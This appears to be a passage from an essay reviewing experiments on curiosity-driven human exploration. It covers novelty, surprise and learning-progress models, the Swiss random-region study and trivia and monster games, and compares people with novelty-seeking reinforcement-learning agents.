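In the first episode, participants didn't know where the goals were and had no feedback on whether they were getting closer, but they still didn't click at random. From the first half of the episode to the second, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about the same amount.

In the other four episodes, participants could return to the goal they knew or look for a better one. The less their goal was worth, the longer they searched and the more of their time they spent in the random region. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the goal's value.

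The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth episode as in the second. An agent that wanted information would have lost interest as it learned that the region was random. But the evidence that people's interest stayed constant is only moderate. The data were 3.7 times more likely if there was no trend than if there was one, and with 21 people a slight decline could have gone unnoticed.

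Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was economically rational for the 2-franc group to keep searching, but think that the group explored the random region too much. It isn't clear how much exploration would have been enough. The discs on the route soon became predictable, so the random region was the natural place to look for another goal. Someone moving at random among 50 images needs about 220 moves, on average, to see them all, and many more to try every disc. The visits by some of the 4-franc group are harder to explain, since they couldn't have earned more money by searching.

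### The maps that participants drew

People might have stayed in the random region because they had lost their way. To check this, the researchers gave each participant a sheet of images at the end and asked them to draw the connections between them. The sheet showed the images from the route and the traps, one image from the random region, and one that had never appeared. Each participant's score was the share of the 13 real links they drew minus the share of the 24 false links they drew. Guessing would score 0 on average, and a perfect map would score 1.

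The three groups averaged between 0.44 and 0.56, and the 2-franc group, which had searched the longest, did best. At least 75 per cent of participants drew each link from the traps to the end of the route, and 30 of the 57 drew them all. 28 per cent also connected the image from the random region to the fourth image of the route. Half of those who did had never made that move, so they had apparently worked out that it was possible.

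Poor learning of the layout therefore doesn't explain the visits. But the maps don't show whether participants had concluded that the random region contained no goal. The sheet included the goal images, but most people drew no links to them, so the researchers left those links out of the analysis. Someone could know the way back and still suspect that a better goal was among the 50 images.

### Separate values for money and for the bonus

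To find out what guided the search, the researchers modelled each participant as a reinforcement-learning agent with two sets of value estimates. One set, Q_ext, estimates the money that will follow from clicking disc a at image s. The other, Q_int, estimates the future bonus. The model combines them when it chooses a disc:

probability of a ∝ exp[β_ext · Q_ext(s, a) + β_int · Q_int(s, a)].

The two weights, β_ext and β_int, determine how strongly money and the bonus affect people's choices, and how random those choices are. The researchers let the weights change after the first episode and differ between the three groups. They therefore assumed that the hope of a better prize affects how much people explore, and used the data to test which bonus people explore for.

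The comparison included three bonuses: surprise, information gain and novelty. Surprise and information gain had their usual definitions, and novelty was −log of an image's share of all visits so far. A fourth version had no bonus, but its estimates of the money from each disc could start high, which made untried discs attractive.

Suppose a participant has spent half of their clicks in the random region, spread evenly over its 50 images, and the other half spread evenly over the eight images of the route and the traps. Each random image then has 1 per cent of the visits and a novelty of 6.6 bits, while each of the other eight has a novelty of 4 bits. This measure of novelty depends only on an image's share of the visits, so these values stay the same as long as the proportions do. A bonus of 1/√n would shrink with every visit, but novelty measured this way can keep drawing people back. If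 the participant has learned the layout, a random move brings 5.6 bits of surprise, a step along the route brings none, and information gain approaches zero everywhere.

An agent that wanted only surprise would stay in the random region permanently. One that wanted only novelty would leave occasionally, because it would eventually have seen the images on the route less often than those in the region. If it visited all 58 images equally often, it would spend about 86 per cent of its time in the region.

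The researchers fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the clicks of the rest. Novelty was the best model for most participants and in each of the three groups, with information gain second overall. The novelty model predicted more than 40 per cent of clicks in the first episode and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from clicks along the known route, which depend more on money than on any bonus.

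Modirshanechi and colleagues say that models like theirs may be better understood as summaries of data than as theories of how people think. Their models have up to 27 free parameters, and they aim to summarise thousands of clicks with about 30 interpretable numbers. They also say they can't be confident that the novelty model reflects the true process. Models based on surprise and information gain reproduced several of the main patterns too, though less accurately.

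They also point out that their task differed from watching static, because participants caused each change of image themselves, as they would by changing channels, and the images showed recognisably different things. The experiment therefore resembles the television with a remote control in the 2018 maze, but it doesn't show that people would watch white noise.

### People who follow their own progress

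Other experiments suggest that people do pay attention to how much they are learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. In each round, players picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether they were right. Three families' food preferences followed rules of increasing difficulty. The fourth family's preferences were random, so there was nothing to learn.

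After some practice with each family, players chose freely among them for 250 rounds. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other group, which could do as it liked, spent 23 per cent of its rounds on the random family, about what chance would give. The learning group spent 37 per cent there, more than on any other family.

The learners presumably chose the random family because they kept getting it wrong, and a high error rate usually means there is more to learn. The knowledge reading attributes the same mistake to the curious agent. These people had been asked to learn, and they spent more time on noise than people who hadn't, so time spent on noise is poor evidence that someone doesn't want knowledge.

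Players also differed in how they chose. Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum of the player's recent success rate and recent progress. Using both predicted choices better than using either alone. Some players mostly chose the families they got wrong most often, while others mostly chose families on which they were making progress. Players in the progress group were less drawn to the random family, and 64 per cent of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who chose what they got wrong.

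This study's measure of progress is slightly vulnerable to noise. It compares a player's success rate in the earlier and later parts of their last 15 guesses, and counts a change in either direction as progress. Someone who guesses at random will show an average change of about 14 percentage points by luck, while someone who always answers correctly will show none. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) defends counting changes in both directions, but also calls for new experiments to distinguish the competing definitions of progress.

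Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that both progress and novelty influence what people explore. In their game, 55 people guessed where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a hedge. They could switch between three characters whenever they liked, and correct guesses earned them nothing. One character's hiding places were very noisy, another's changed often but were otherwise easy to predict, and the third was in between.

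Players tended to leave a character when their predictions stopped improving. When choosing the next one, they preferred characters they had seen less of and characters on which they were likely to make more progress. Novelty had the larger effect, but that effect faded over time. Afterwards, players liked the noisiest character least. A later study, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), found that 102 children playing a similar game also preferred novelty and progress.

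### When novelty is worth seeking

These results may differ because the tasks rewarded different kinds of exploration. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, ask what a learner should be curious about if knowledge is useful only when it is needed later. Let p be the probability that the learner will meet a certain thing again, and c the probability of responding to it correctly. The value of everything the learner knows is then the sum of p · c over all things. If c rises with the number of past encounters, h, as 1 − e^(−γh), then one more encounter adds value at the rate

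γ · p · e^(−γh),

where γ is how quickly the learner can learn about the thing. Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity approximates this quantity.

If the future is unrelated to the past, familiar and unfamiliar things are equally likely to come up, and curiosity should be highest for whatever is newest. But if things that came up often before are likely to come up again, curiosity should peak for moderately familiar things, because completely new things are unlikely to matter and there is little left to learn about very familiar ones. The peak should come when the learner has a 63 per cent chance of responding correctly. Someone in San Francisco would normally be more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, but this could change if they were about to move there.

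Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. Participants could see the answer to any question if they waited ten seconds, and they later earned money for answering ten of the questions. When the ten were more likely to be questions participants already felt confident about, they mostly chose to see answers they were moderately sure of. When the ten were chosen at random, they preferred the answers they knew least about.

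In the Swiss experiment, a goal that a participant hadn't found could not be among the images they already knew well, so it was sensible to look among rare images, much as it was sensible to choose new questions when the test was random. Participants also made no explicit predictions that could be marked, so they had no easy way to measure their progress. The monster and hedge games had no hidden prize, repeated the same few options throughout, and gave feedback on every guess.

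The analysis also helps explain why people who were trying to learn chose the random monsters. When there is nothing to learn about something, γ is zero, and a perfectly informed learner is not curious about it. But people have to estimate γ, and those who expected a test on all four families had a reason to keep trying. In a second experiment by Dubey and Griffiths, people practised a hard game more when they knew it would probably appear in the round that paid a bonus.

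People may also seek novelty because it is easier to track than information gain. *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, a preprint of the Swiss study posted in January 2025, points out that measuring novelty only requires counting how often each image has appeared, whereas measuring information gain requires a model of how the images are connected. Seeking novelty might therefore be the best strategy for someone with limited time and memory, even if it sometimes draws them to noise.

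No direct comparison has settled this disagreement. The Swiss study did not test a measure of progress like the one in the monster game. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main model because, in their game, a family's novelty depended entirely on how often the player had already chosen it. Individual differences could also explain part of the disagreement. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that results for a whole group can mix people who explore for different reasons.

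### From choices to desires

Even if novelty best predicts people's clicks, they may not want novelty. Suppose someone has lost her keys and searches every drawer she hasn't opened yet. A model that gave her a bonus for unopened drawers would predict her behaviour very well, but she wants her keys and will stop as soon as she finds them. The 2-franc group may likewise have wanted a better prize.

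The effect of the prizes supports this. Detours didn't reduce the payment, so anyone who simply enjoyed new images could have kept looking at them whatever their goal was worth. But the groups with less to gain from searching spent less time in the random region, which suggests that much of the searching was for money. Without the bonus, the model predicted people's clicks less well, but that version represents hope only as a high starting estimate for each disc and doesn't include the inference that a missing goal must be somewhere the participant hasn't looked.

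The 4-franc group provides better evidence that people want novelty for its own sake, because searching couldn't earn them a better prize. Even so, some participants may have been looking for a shortcut to the goal, or clicked the wrong disc. Others may have wanted to know how the environment worked, and used unfamiliar images as a rough guide to where they could find out. That would be a desire for knowledge, even though novelty would predict their choices.

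Researchers could separate some of these desires by telling participants that the random region contains no goal and no shortcut. Those who had wanted money or a quicker route should then avoid it, while those who enjoyed new images should still visit. Researchers could also ask people why they went there. The Swiss study's published results are based on clicks and maps, but the players in the hedge game did report their preferences, and the noisiest character was the least popular. People can be wrong about their own desires, but their reports are evidence that a standard curious agent can't provide.

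People can also reconsider what they want. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the 4-franc group to people who scroll endlessly through new videos on social media instead of doing something with a clearer reward. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may decide that the videos weren't worth it and delete the app. That decision would be evidence of the second standard that compulsion requires. The experiment provides no such evidence, because it didn't measure whether participants regretted their detours or tried to avoid them. The model's two sets of values aren't evidence of it either, since the model just adds them together. Scrolling also differs from the experiment because the supply of videos is practically unlimited and viewers may enjoy or learn from them.

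The comparison with artificial agents is strongest for behaviour. When the researchers ran 1,500 simulated novelty-seekers in the same environment, the agents reproduced the main patterns in the human data, including the long searches of the 2-franc group. The match is partly built in, because the researchers had fitted the agents to the participants' clicks, and they describe it as a check on the model rather than a prediction made in advance. It still shows that one simple rule can generate much of what people did.

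The human results, like the behaviour of simple animals, show that an agent can fail to leave a source of noise and still have desires. But they don't show which desire a captured agent has, since the people in these experiments could have made similar choices for several reasons.
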